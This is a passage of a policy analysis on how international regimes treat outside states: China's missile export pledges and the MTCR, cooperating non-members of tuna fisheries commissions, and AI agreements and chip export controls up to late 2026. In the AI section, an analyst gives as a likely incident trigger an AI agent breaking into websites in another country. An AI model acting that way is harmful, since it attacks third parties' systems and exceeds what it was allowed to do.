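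On 21 November 2000, China promised not to help any country "in any way" to develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. The pledge did not mention the Missile Technology Control Regime, as the Arms Control Association pointed out, but used the regime's limits of a 500-kilogram payload and a 300-kilometre range. Scoblic (2000) reports in *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* that, in exchange, the United States waived sanctions for past transfers to Pakistan and Iran and agreed to resume processing satellite licence applications, though it did not promise to approve them.

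Washington had learned from the earlier exchanges to limit the waiver. Washington File's *Excerpts of Boucher Statement* (2000) quotes the State Department's spokesman, Richard Boucher, as saying that the waiver did not apply to any future transfers. The United States also imposed sanctions on the Pakistani and Iranian buyers. At a State Department (2000) briefing the next day, a reporter asked how this promise differed from earlier ones, which Republicans complained China had broken. Boucher answered that China had said it would put a set of policies into effect.

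In the first months of 2001, a Chinese company reportedly sent Pakistan 12 shipments of parts for its Shaheen missiles. American officials had protested to China by July, and on 1 September they imposed two-year sanctions on the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation. Because American law treats a Chinese company as part of the government's whole missile, space, electronics and military aircraft sector, the sanctions stopped satellite exports to all of China.

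Part of the dispute was over whether the November 2000 pledge covered contracts that Chinese firms had already signed. The pledge contained no agreed rule for these contracts, and in February 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the US national security adviser, was still urging China to stop exempting them.

### The export law and the failed application

China published its missile export regulations in August 2002, shortly before an American official arrived to prepare for a presidential summit. China modelled the control list on the Annex but did not include the strong presumption against selling Category I goods. Outlook India (2002) quoted Boucher as calling the regulations "potentially an important step". The Bush administration left its 2001 sanctions in place because it doubted that China would enforce the rules.

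In September 2003, the United States imposed sanctions on NORINCO, a Chinese state arms manufacturer, for sending missile technology to an unnamed country. The law also called for a ban on imports from much of China's state industry, which by one estimate could have affected $12 billion of goods. The administration waived the import ban for a year, renewed the waiver several times and made it permanent in 2007. The threat of sanctions was therefore weakest where they would also have been most expensive for the United States.

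China applied to join the missile regime in 2004. Brockmann and colleagues report that several members opposed the application, including the United States, which cited weaknesses in China's missile export controls. Russia supported it. Some American critics also feared that China would gain access to intelligence, escape certain sanctions and use its veto to block tighter rules. They could later cite China's membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which did not stop its reactor sales to Pakistan. China is still outside the missile regime, which has admitted only India since 2004.

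### What an adherent gets

A state that follows the regime's rules without joining is called an adherent, but the word means different things in American law and in the regime.

The US Code's *Transfers of missile equipment or technology by foreign persons* sets out the sanctions. If a foreign firm knowingly helps a country outside the regime to build Category I missiles, the president must penalise it. For Category II goods, the firm loses missile-related government contracts and export licences for two years. For Category I goods, it loses all US government contracts and all licences for military goods for at least two years. The president can waive the penalties if he or she determines that a waiver is essential to national security and gives Congress 45 working days' notice.

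The penalties generally do not apply to exports that an adherent's government has lawfully authorised, or to goods sold to a buyer in an adherent country. The United States can also drop its sanctions if it is satisfied with an adherent's prosecution of the exporter. This gives an adherent's government much of the responsibility for policing its own firms, which is valuable to a state with a large missile industry.

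The U.S. Code's *Authority relating to MTCR adherents* defines an adherent as an MTCR member or any state that controls missile goods to MTCR standards under an international understanding with the United States. Congress tightened this definition in 1999. An understanding reached after 1 January 2000 counts only if the state specifically agrees not to make the prohibited exports, or accepts that the United States may still impose sanctions. When American action makes a state an adherent, the president must report this to Congress, and the intelligence services must submit any credible evidence of prohibited transfers in the previous two years. The United States used this law against Chinese firms in 2001 and 2003, which suggests that it did not consider China's promises enough to qualify for the exemption for adherents.

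The regime's own procedure for outside states is much easier. Members had always encouraged them to follow the guidelines, and in 2014 created a formal way to do so. A state writes to the point of contact in Paris, declaring that it has the necessary controls and will apply the guidelines to everything in the Annex. WorldECR's *Ringing the changes* quotes the members' statement that this must include "any subsequent changes"; China's promises had left open whether later changes were covered. The members do not vote on the declaration, and no one inspects the state's exports.

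Only Estonia and Latvia were using the procedure in April 2017, according to Murphy (2017). Kazakhstan had joined them by 2022, and the MTCR's *Membership* page now lists Cyprus as well. NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* adds that Israel, Macedonia, Romania and Slovakia have adhered less formally.

Formal adherents get public acknowledgement on the regime's website and in its annual statements. They can't attend as observers, because the regime has no observer status. The guidelines and the Annex are already public, but members don't share their intelligence or guidance on good practice with adherents. Brockmann and colleagues recommend offering adherents more, since so few states have found the status worth having.

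None of the four formal adherents has become a member, mostly because existing members have opposed their admission. Türkiye has blocked Cyprus for years, and other members have opposed Kazakhstan. Estonia and Latvia belong to the European Union and NATO, and Russia has refused to admit any more states from either since 2004. Before the formal procedure existed, Russia and South Africa both promised to follow the guidelines and then joined in 1995. China applied twelve years after its first promises. These cases give little reason to fear that adherence keeps states from joining. In the payoff model, adherents receive so little of the members' access that a state able to join has good reason to do so.

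### Whether the pledges changed Chinese exports

Supporters of engagement regard the pledges as steps in a real change of policy. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Skip Sanctions After China Arms Vow* recalled in 2000 that China had insisted for years that it could sell missile parts to any country willing to pay. By 2002 China had a published law against uncontrolled sales. Kan also describes a shift from delivering hardware to providing more ambiguous technical assistance. The US intelligence report for 2011 described the Chinese suppliers of Pakistan's missile programmes as "primarily private", which would fit a government that had gained more control over its state firms.

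Critics reply that China obtained concessions several times in return for the same promise. By January 2015, the Obama administration had sanctioned Chinese entities for weapons proliferation 18 times. Between 2004 and 2014, the United States sanctioned the trader Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee, or his companies 14 times for supplying Iran's missile programme. China did not arrest him, although foreign reporters were able to contact him. The shift to technical assistance is also less reassuring than it sounds, because Chinese help enabled Pakistan to produce its own missiles and so reduced its need to import them.

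The critics are right about the pledges on their own. In 1992 and again in early 2001, China had made a promise and the United States had waived its sanctions, but China had no published missile export law. Both times, supplies to Pakistan continued in the following months.

There is better evidence that sanctions had an effect, though a slow one, mainly on large state companies. By 2006 NORINCO and other sanctioned firms were seeking American training in export controls and setting up compliance offices. In 2008 the United States lifted one set of sanctions on China Great Wall Industry Corporation, which had set up such an office. Kan concludes that the penalties had hurt these companies' business. But a compliance office did not guarantee that a firm would follow the rules. In 2011 NORINCO and two other firms tried to sell $200 million of arms to Libya despite a UN embargo.

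The 2002 regulations gave Chinese officials legal grounds to refuse a sale or punish an exporter, which a diplomatic promise did not. The pledge of 2000 helped bring about the regulations, since it committed China to publish such rules. But it was not the only reason, because China issued them while under sanctions and just before a summit. As Li's case shows, the law achieved little where the government did not use it.

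The United States gave up less for the 2000 pledge than the announcement suggested. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2003) notes that China had launched no commercial satellites since 2000, and that no president had approved a new satellite export since 1998. The larger concession was waiving the penalties over the M-11 missiles, which Pakistan kept.

### Relying on foreign intelligence

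Intelligence services discovered many of the transfers, but discovery did not determine the response. Under American law, a formal finding against a firm triggers sanctions unless the president waives them. An administration that wants good relations with the exporter's government therefore has a reason to ask for more proof. This may help explain why the finding on the M-11s took eight years. An inspectorate, by contrast, can report a violation without having to decide the punishment.

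Intelligence can also be wrong. In 1993 the United States suspected a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapon ingredients to Iran and insisted on an inspection, which found none. Kan says the incident left lasting resentment in China and made it harder to get Chinese help inspecting other ships. She adds that the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq after the 2003 invasion may have increased China's doubts about American intelligence.

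The arrangement was weak on legitimacy for a related reason. The United States negotiated the promises, judged whether China had kept them and decided on the penalties. Meanwhile, it was selling arms to Taiwan, which a Chinese official called "also a kind of proliferation". Other governments could rarely see the evidence, and China had no neutral body to appeal to. China also could not earn a clean record, because no one could certify that a transfer had not taken place.

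The pledges did give Washington a standard to cite when it protested. Anyone could also check whether China had published the export rules it promised. Satellite licences were a suitable reward for such uncertain promises because the United States could stop issuing them as soon as it lost confidence in China's conduct.

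## Cooperating non-members of fisheries commissions

A government that wants its ships to catch tuna on the high seas can join the regional fisheries commission, through which governments limit the catch of a shared stock, or apply to be a cooperating non-member. A cooperating non-member follows the commission's rules and reports its catches, and the commission reviews its status every year. These terms are more definite than those of China's promises on missile exports, which it made to a government that had no inspectors to check them.

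### Why the commissions need outsiders

Tuna cross whole oceans, and any country's ships may fish for them more than 200 nautical miles from the coast. A ship there is subject mainly to the laws of its flag state, the country where it is registered. When a commission's members cut their catch, ships registered in non-member states can take the fish they leave. Members' shipowners can also re-register their ships in those states, and the preamble to the 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement lists "vessel reflagging to escape controls" as a problem.

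Article 8 of the Agreement, as published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, allows only a commission's members and states that agree to apply its measures to fish the stocks those measures cover. Any state with a real interest in the fishery may join, and the terms of joining must not discriminate against it. Article 17 forbids states that neither join nor agree to apply the measures from licensing their ships to fish those stocks. Members must exchange information about those states' ships and take lawful steps to deter any that undermine the measures.

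The Agreement thus treats outsiders that follow the rules like members in granting access, though it does not promise them an equal share. But the Agreement is a treaty, so a state that has not ratified it can ignore Article 17. Commissions reach such states mainly through trade. The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) keeps a record of authorised ships, which is open only to members and cooperating non-members. Both groups must refuse southern bluefin from any ship not on the record. This works well because Japan, the main market for southern bluefin, is a member.

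### How a state gets the status and keeps it

The table compares the current rules of three commissions: the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT, 2021); WCPFC, which covers the Western and Central Pacific (*Cooperating Non-Members*, 2019); and CCSBT (*Resolution to Establish the Status of Cooperating Non-Member of the Extended Commission*, 2003).

| | ICCAT | WCPFC | CCSBT |
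|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Outsiders fishing for the commission's species | Outsiders that fish in the area, intend to, or have an interest in the fishery | Outsiders that catch the fish or whose waters it crosses, at the commission's invitation |
| Data | Past catches where available, details of the fleet, and everything members report | The full record of past catches, details of the fleet, and everything members report | A yearly review of the fishery and everything members report |
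| Undertakings | Respect the rules and explain how it makes its ships comply | Obey the rules, answer alleged violations and let inspectors board its ships on the high seas | Obey the rules, including those on tracking ships and documenting catches |
| Fee | Voluntary, at least half of a member's | Half of a member's | None |
| Catch | What the rules for each stock allow | What the commission allows, given the state of the stock and the needs of island states, among other things | A limit negotiated with the members |
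| Voice | No vote | Observer | May speak and make proposals, but not vote |
| Renewal | Yearly, unless the members revoke it | One year at a time, on a new application | Yearly check against its written commitments |
| If it breaks the rules | Members may revoke the status | Members may revoke the status or impose sanctions | Members may use their action plan of 2000 or take other steps |

In the Pacific, a technical committee examines each application and sends its advice to the applicant, which can add information before the commission decides. CCSBT and the applicant exchange letters setting out the commitments, which can include terms negotiated for that state alone.

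The Pacific commission has changed what it wants from cooperators. Under its first rule, WCPFC (2004), it considered an applicant's views on joining the convention and merely invited a financial contribution. Under the 2019 rule, it asks why the applicant wants the status but no longer lists views on joining among the criteria. It also requires an explicit commitment to pay, except from applicants that are not eligible for membership. WCPFC's *Template for Cooperating Non-Member Requests* (2025) puts the payment at 50 percent of a member's contribution.

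A cooperating non-member in the Atlantic keeps its status from year to year unless the members revoke it, while one in the Pacific loses its status each year unless the members renew it. The Pacific rule gives the commission more leverage, because the state has to answer questions every year to keep its status.

Ligaiula reports from the commission's meeting in Manila that such questions led four of the eight applicants for 2026 to fill gaps the technical committee had found in their files. Curaçao owed data on catches transferred between ships, Viet Nam owed comments on its compliance record, and Ecuador and El Salvador had not answered an audit of their ship-tracking systems. All four sent what was missing before the commission decided, although Ecuador did so late. All eight had paid their 2025 contributions in full. The committee had less success with other requests. The Bahamas, Ecuador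 and Liberia did not explain why they had missed its meeting, and no applicant corrected the discrepancies the committee had found between the fishing described in its application and its actual fishing.

### Whether cooperators go on to join

If the status were a comfortable substitute for membership, states would keep it rather than join. The next table uses the commissions' records to show what happened to the states that held it. The main source for the Atlantic is ICCAT's *Historique des mesures prises par la Commission à la suite de l'examen* (2024), which lists the commission's decisions on each state from 2012 to 2023.

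| State or entity | Commission | First year on record | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Salvador | ICCAT | 2012 | Joined in 2014 |
| Curaçao | ICCAT | Before 2012 | Joined in 2014 |
| Costa Rica | ICCAT | 2016 | Joined in 2024 |
| Bolivia | ICCAT | 2013 | Still holds the status |
| Suriname | ICCAT | Before 2012 | Still holds the status |
| Taiwan, as Chinese Taipei | ICCAT | Before 2012 | Still holds the status |
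| Guyana | ICCAT | Before 2012 | Lost it in 2012, regained it in 2014 and still holds it |
| Colombia | ICCAT | Before 2013 | Lost it in 2013, regained it in 2019 and lost it again in 2020 |
| Philippines | CCSBT | 2005 or earlier | Never joined |
| South Africa | CCSBT | 2006 | Joined in 2016 |
| European Union | CCSBT | 2006 | Joined in 2015 |
| Curaçao, El Salvador, Liberia, Panama | WCPFC | 2025 or earlier | Reapplied for 2026 |
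| Bahamas, Ecuador, Thailand, Viet Nam | WCPFC | 2025 or earlier | Reapplied for 2026 |

Of the eleven holders of cooperating non-member status in the Atlantic and southern bluefin commissions, five joined, four still have the status, and two no longer have it but did not join. This count excludes the Pacific rows because they list only current holders, which leaves out states that have since joined. Indonesia was a cooperating non-member in the Pacific before it joined in 2013. Belize, Mexico and Nicaragua also held the status there but did not join.

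Curaçao, El Salvador, Liberia and Panama, all cooperating non-members in the Pacific, belong to ICCAT, so they have no general objection to joining a tuna commission. They may be outside the Pacific commission because it is harder to join. ICCAT is open to any member of the United Nations. In the Pacific, the governments that negotiated the convention had a right to join, but any other state needs an invitation that all the members agree to. The members have reasons to invite few states, since a new member would get a vote, whereas they can limit a cooperator's fishing rights and reconsider its status each year. Cooperating status in the Pacific therefore seems to replace membership at least partly because that suits the existing members.

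The European Union also waited because the rules did not allow it to join. According to European Sources Online, it became a cooperating non-member of the southern bluefin commission in 2006, and the commission changed its rules in 2013 so that an organisation of states could become a member. The Council decision on the EU's membership (European Union, 2015) adds that the EU had been seeking an amendment to the convention itself since 2009, without a conclusive result.

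Bolivia, Guyana and Suriname are the most worrying cases for a treaty's designers. As UN members, all three could join ICCAT, yet they have been cooperators for most of the time since 2013 or earlier. For a small fleet, access without full dues may be better than a vote. These states resemble A in the payoff model, which would have joined if the members had not offered something better. ICCAT first asked cooperators for contributions in 2024, and Costa Rica joined that year. This fits the model, in which states are more likely to join when the outside option becomes more expensive, but it is only one case.

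A state can become a member without first being a cooperating non-member. The Gambia, Grenada, Guinea-Bissau and Liberia all joined ICCAT between 2014 and 2019 without appearing in its record as cooperators. Before Grenada joined, ICCAT sent it two letters asking for its catch statistics and then formally identified it as having failed in its duties, a finding that can lead to trade sanctions. Five non-members that ICCAT had sanctioned also became members: Panama in 1999, Honduras in 2001, Belize in 2005, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines in 2006 and Sierra Leone in 2008. The last three joined at least three years after their sanctions ended, so the sanctions can hardly have been the only reason. Landlocked Bolivia, whose flag foreign owners could use, was under sanctions from 2002 to 2011 and became a cooperator two years later.

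These numbers do not show what any state would have done without the offer. El Salvador became a cooperator in 2012 and a member two years later, but it may already have been planning to join. States that expect to join may be more likely to apply for the status, which would make it look like a better route to membership than it is. There are also too few cases to separate the effect of the status from that of fees, sanctions or fleet size. Still, some states did join after getting recognition, which rules out the strongest form of the objection, that such states never join.

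### Refusals and revocations

Between 2012 and 2023, ICCAT revoked the status three times, once from Guyana and twice from Colombia. It also refused Guyana in 2013.

Guyana regained the status in 2014, but its reporting remained poor. ICCAT noted shortcomings in 2015, 2016 and 2017 but renewed the status each time. It formally identified Guyana every year from 2019 to 2021 and lifted the identification in 2022. ICCAT (2025), a collection of compliance letters and replies, shows that Guyana received another letter that year. Losing the status seems to have made Guyana want it back, but not to have fixed the poor reporting that led to the loss.

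Colombia lost its cooperating status for the second time a year after regaining it. ICCAT's history contains no catch figures, so it does not show whether Colombian ships fished more or less afterwards. Once a state's status is revoked, it is no longer bound by its promise to report, and the commission may lose the data it wanted.

A commission can penalize a cooperating non-member more precisely by cutting its quota. In 2005 ICCAT's members cut Taiwan's 2006 bigeye tuna quota by about 70 percent after finding that its fleet had been disguising catches. Taiwan's government then scrapped more than a hundred large fishing ships. This is the clearest sign in any of these commissions that conditions on an outsider changed what happened at sea, and Taiwan remained a cooperator throughout.

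In 2005 the Philippines was the only cooperating non-member of the southern bluefin tuna commission (CCSBT), according to *Cooperating Non-members*, a CCSBT paper for that year's meeting. The 2006 paper of the same title reported that the Philippines was following the rules on authorised ships and trade documents but had not supplied several months of catch data. It may have followed those rules more closely because they affect whether a cargo can be sold, while a missing monthly report has no such immediate effect.

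Members do not always comply either. In 2025 ICCAT wrote to Saint Vincent and the Grenadines about recurrent reporting problems and repeated overfishing of its quota. It also sent letters to the United States and the United Kingdom, but none to Bolivia or Taiwan, which are cooperating non-members. If a commission judged ships by whether their flag state had joined, it would have misjudged several of these fleets.

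### Taiwan as a fishing entity

Taiwan has one of the world's largest tuna fleets, so the commissions could not control the catch without it. Since Taiwan, which China claims as part of its territory, could not join as a state, the negotiators of the Fish Stocks Agreement used a term that describes its activity, "fishing entities". Article 1, as printed in the Centre for International Law's *1995 Agreement for the Implementation of the Provisions of the United Nations* (1995), applies the treaty "mutatis mutandis", or with the necessary changes, to "other fishing entities whose vessels fish on the high seas".

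Under Article 17, a commission's members must ask fishing entities to cooperate fully, so that the rules apply "de facto" as widely as possible. In return, the entities are to receive benefits "commensurate with their commitment to comply". Neither article calls a fishing entity a state or a party to the Agreement. China could therefore accept Taiwanese participation without conceding anything about Taiwan's status, and Taiwan could get a share of the fish by obeying the rules.

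The commissions treat fishing entities in different ways. CCSBT created a second body, the Extended Commission, which does most of its work and which fishing entities can join. They take on the same obligations as states, including the fee. The Extended Commission's decisions become those of the original commission unless that commission decides otherwise. Taiwan joined in 2002 as the "Fishing Entity of Taiwan", a name that would have been harder to agree on if China had been a member. In ICCAT and the Pacific commission, where China is a member, Taiwan takes part as "Chinese Taipei". It is a full participant in the Pacific commission but only a cooperator in ICCAT, whose convention does not allow entities outside the United Nations to become members.

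ICCAT's members have agreed to change that through an annex to their amended convention, which would give a fishing entity most of the rights and duties of a member, but only if it obtained cooperating status by 10 July 2013. A draft ICCAT resolution (2019) stated that Chinese Taipei was the only entity to meet this condition and that no other would be eligible. The UK government's *Protocol to Amend the International Convention for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas* (2023) cites the resolution as adopted by the members.

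The cut-off date turned a general category into a named exception, which probably made the amendment easier to accept for China and any other government worried that a breakaway territory might use the same route. The date is harder to defend in principle, because an entity that began fishing responsibly in 2014 could never qualify. Still, Taiwan had been cooperating for years before it received the better terms, and the fishing commissions allowed it to be judged by its conduct, which the members of the ozone and chemical weapons treaties have not done.

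### Who gets the fish and who pays

Unless a commission raises the total catch limit, whatever it allots to cooperators reduces what members can catch, so members have a direct interest in keeping the status narrow. Both ICCAT and the Pacific commission warn in their rules against using the status to bring in surplus ships from other regions. The Pacific commission must also consider the needs of small island states and of coastal communities that depend mainly on fishing, whose claims a distant fleet could displace.

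In a proposal to ICCAT (2021), Japan argued that fairness required a balance between the right to a share of the catch and the duty to contribute to the budget. Cooperating non-members had been receiving catch shares without owing contributions. Japan suggested that they pay at least half of what they would owe as members, with the figure open to negotiation. It also wanted the commission to be able to consider their payments when it divided up the catch.

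Japan got part of what it wanted. The rule adopted that year calls for the 50 percent contribution but keeps it voluntary, and a cooperator that does not pay only has to explain why. The commission may consider payment when deciding on conservation measures in general, but the explicit reference to dividing the catch is gone. Cooperators can also direct their money to particular research projects or funds, but the rule does not give members this choice for their dues.

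The complaint is partly fair, because a commission has to pay for scientists, databases and meetings, and cooperators use the results. The fee should also reflect what the status provides. The Pacific commission comes closest to this, charging half a member's fee for observer status and limited fishing rights. CCSBT charges nothing and lets cooperators speak and make proposals, though they still have to accept a catch limit.

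Despite these drawbacks, the commissions get catch records from fleets that might otherwise report nothing, and in the Pacific they also get the right to board those fleets' ships. Even incomplete records help, because scientists who do not know how many fish an outside fleet takes may set the limit too high for everyone. Japan's proposal kept cooperating non-member status. Excluding the cooperators would nominally have saved some quota, but the commission would have needed another way to count their catch.

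## Outsiders in today's AI agreements and chip controls

The tuna commissions can judge an outsider by whether it respects their catch limits. As of December 2026, no treaty limits frontier AI development, so outside states have no comparable limits to respect. Governments have a human rights convention that is not yet in force, several voluntary codes and declarations, and a new dialogue between the United States and China. Access to advanced AI chips is the main benefit that already depends partly on a state's conduct, and the United States largely decides who gets them.

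### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

In late September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that they were due to meet by November. The dialogue's name follows the Trump administration's practice of writing "super intelligence" for AI in official documents. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in November described a direct channel for the two governments to warn each other of serious AI incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

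Even a warning channel needs much preparation. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

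Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that none of the written statements released after the talks included this agreement. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control.

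The Shenzhen understanding, unlike China's missile pledges, has no agreed text that either government can cite later, and neither has accepted a limit on the models its companies may build. Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two presidents were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

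### A convention that binds nobody yet

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states, adopted a convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law in May 2024. The convention is formally a binding treaty, but it concerns how governments and companies use AI and does not limit what a model can do. It also does not cover national defence.

The convention will enter into force after five ratifications, including at least three by member states of the Council of Europe. The European Union, which is not a member state, ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In September the Union was still the only one to have ratified, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on why the convention has stalled. The convention therefore needs four more ratifications and has no parties in the strict sense.

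About twenty governments and organisations have signed the Council of Europe's AI convention. CADE's *Bosnia and Herzegovina signs Council of Europe’s AI Framework Convention* (2025) counted Bosnia as the eighteenth signatory, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists Armenia and Albania as signing in 2026. The United States, Britain and Israel signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. China and India have not signed.

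Non-European countries that helped to draft the convention, such as the United States and Japan, could sign it at once. Others, including China, cannot join yet. They have to wait until the convention is in force, and then need an invitation that all the parties agree to.

The convention does not restrict trade with outsiders or deny them technology, so they lose nothing by staying out. Signatories get most of the political credit without ratifying. Portfolio reports that the lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls this "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty that for now works mainly as a signal. A hesitant government has two reasons to sign without ratifying. Ratification requires work at home, such as parliamentary approval and a review of national law, and once in force, the convention would create a conference of the parties to interpret the rules and follow how members apply them.

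### Voluntary groups and the military declaration

Joining the Hiroshima Process is much easier. The G7 countries began it in 2023 and agreed on principles and a code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. In 2024 Japan opened a Friends Group for governments that support them. The group started with 49 countries and regions, including the G7. China does not belong. A government joins by expressing support, and nobody checks what it does at home, so membership is even weaker evidence of conduct than adherence to the missile regime. Companies can publish answers to a questionnaire on how they manage risks, but the answers are self-reported.

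The institutes in the international network of AI safety institutes compare methods of testing models and have run tests together. The United States brought together the network's ten founding members in November 2024. They were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 the members replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science". China is not a member, but in 2025 several Chinese research bodies formed their own association to deal with foreign institutes.

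China's absence from the network is a practical problem because Chinese companies make some of the most capable models. If testers in different countries measure a dangerous ability differently, their governments may disagree about whether a model has it. The exchange on testing that Bessent described could partly address this problem without making China a member. It would be a modest example of engaging an outsider on a specific task, though the network's other members would not take part.

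In February 2026, 35 of the 85 states attending a summit in Spain signed a declaration on the responsible military use of AI. France, Germany, Britain and South Korea signed, but the United States and China did not, though both had endorsed a milder text at the first of these summits in 2023. The declaration is not binding and gives signatories no benefit that other states lack, so the two largest military powers had little reason to sign once the text became more specific. Nine months later, the American and Chinese presidents reportedly accepted one of the declaration's central ideas, human involvement, on terms they set themselves and with no one to verify compliance.

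### What a chip licence depends on

Chips are different because a government can withhold them. American companies design most of the chips used to train frontier models, and American export law also covers many chips made abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports need a licence. It can set licence conditions on who uses the chips, for what purpose, how the buyer protects them and whether the buyer may resell them.

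For a short time, BIS had a scheme that came much closer to using published criteria. From October 2024, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*, data centres in certain countries could qualify in advance by meeting strict requirements, including physical and computer security standards. American suppliers could then ship to them without a separate licence each time. The Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025 went further. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* says the rule was meant to open the largest chip clusters to countries and companies willing to accept safety and security measures. But it also exempted a group of close allies from most of the limits, so access did not depend on conduct alone.

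The Trump administration never enforced the diffusion rule and formally repealed it in November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's summary of the change, notes that the repeal also removed the scheme for data centres.

Chinese buyers can now get some chips too. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau reviews applications for licences to sell certain chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them. The change mainly helped sales of Nvidia's H200, which is less powerful than the company's newest chips. An exporter may send China no more than half the volume it sells to American customers, and the buyer must screen its own customers. These conditions protect American supply and are meant to keep the chips away from the Chinese military, but they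 don't restrict which models a Chinese developer can train.

### The United Arab Emirates as the favoured buyer

The American agreements with the Gulf states attach far more conditions to chip access than the Chinese licences do. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a partnership that included a vast data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to invest in American data centres and to bring its security rules closer to American ones to keep chips from reaching China. G42, the country's leading AI company, had already removed Chinese equipment and sold Chinese investments to reassure Washington. That November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

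In July 2026 the United States gave the UAE much better terms. The new rule, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lists who can buy advanced chips without a licence.

| Recipient in the UAE | Access to advanced chips | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Does not extend to state-owned companies or contractors |
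| G42 and its affiliate Core42 | No licence | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, and their subsidiaries | No licence | General bans on dangerous uses and users still apply, as they do to everyone here |
| MGX, a state-backed investor | Licence needed | BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Any other company | Licence needed | May apply for approved status, with a decision within 30 days |

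BIS credited the UAE with a strong system for controlling sensitive trade and with promises to protect American technology. It also cited the country's ties to the United States: its status as a Major Defense Partner, its role in the American campaign against Iran (Operation Epic Fury), and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. A country with equally strict controls that had stayed out of the war could not tell from these reasons whether it would qualify.

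The same mixture appears in how American export law classifies countries. The law has separate columns for members of four multilateral export control groups, including the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the missile regime. India entered a favoured country category called A:5 in 2018, after joining three of the four groups. The July rule put the UAE in A:5 even though it belongs to none of them, but with tighter limits on which companies could benefit.

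BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with Emirati authorities to watch for diversion. The July rule includes no figure for chips delivered and no inspection results. BIS expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year, which saves exporters paperwork but gives officials fewer chances to examine a sale before it happens. The figure of 35,000 chips per company was a ceiling on sales, so it does not show how many chips are running in Abu Dhabi or who is using them.

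Under the rule's expiry provision, G42 and Core42 must apply for approval only if they fail to "become U.S. companies" by April 2027. BIS would then consider their compliance record, among other things. The expiry date would be a good safeguard if renewal always depended on that record.

### Countries suspected of passing chips on

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the opposite approach in November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, which BIS considers more likely than most countries to divert them. Chips for companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the companies meet reporting requirements. BIS can add other countries, and it warned that those that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose their standing under American export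 law.

The rule also covers computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. A data centre anywhere needs authorisation if it provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates that to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The largest training clusters have more than 100,000 chips, so the rule applies even to fairly small rentals. Exporters must obtain records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who ultimately owns or controls them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that refusal to provide this information counts as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before the sale.

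There was some evidence against the named countries. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation said in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that Southeast Asia had long been a hub for chips going to China or rented by Chinese developers. According to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand. Fedasiuk found Brazil's inclusion harder to explain, and said other countries the rule leaves out might also deserve attention.

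BIS does consider conduct when it decides on licences, looking at how well a country controls its exports and how far it cooperates with American enforcement, as Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports. But American companies are exempt, so Microsoft can supply a new data centre in Malaysia without a licence while a Malaysian company with the same security cannot. It may be easier for Washington to punish an American parent company for a breach, but the Malaysian company could not get the same treatment by improving its security.

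The new checks could still produce real controls, because they reach data centres that no treaty covers. Shortly before the rule, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. American pressure over diversion may have prompted that announcement. Fedasiuk called the rule a major step and said it would "come down to enforcement".

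### Pax Silica and India's signature

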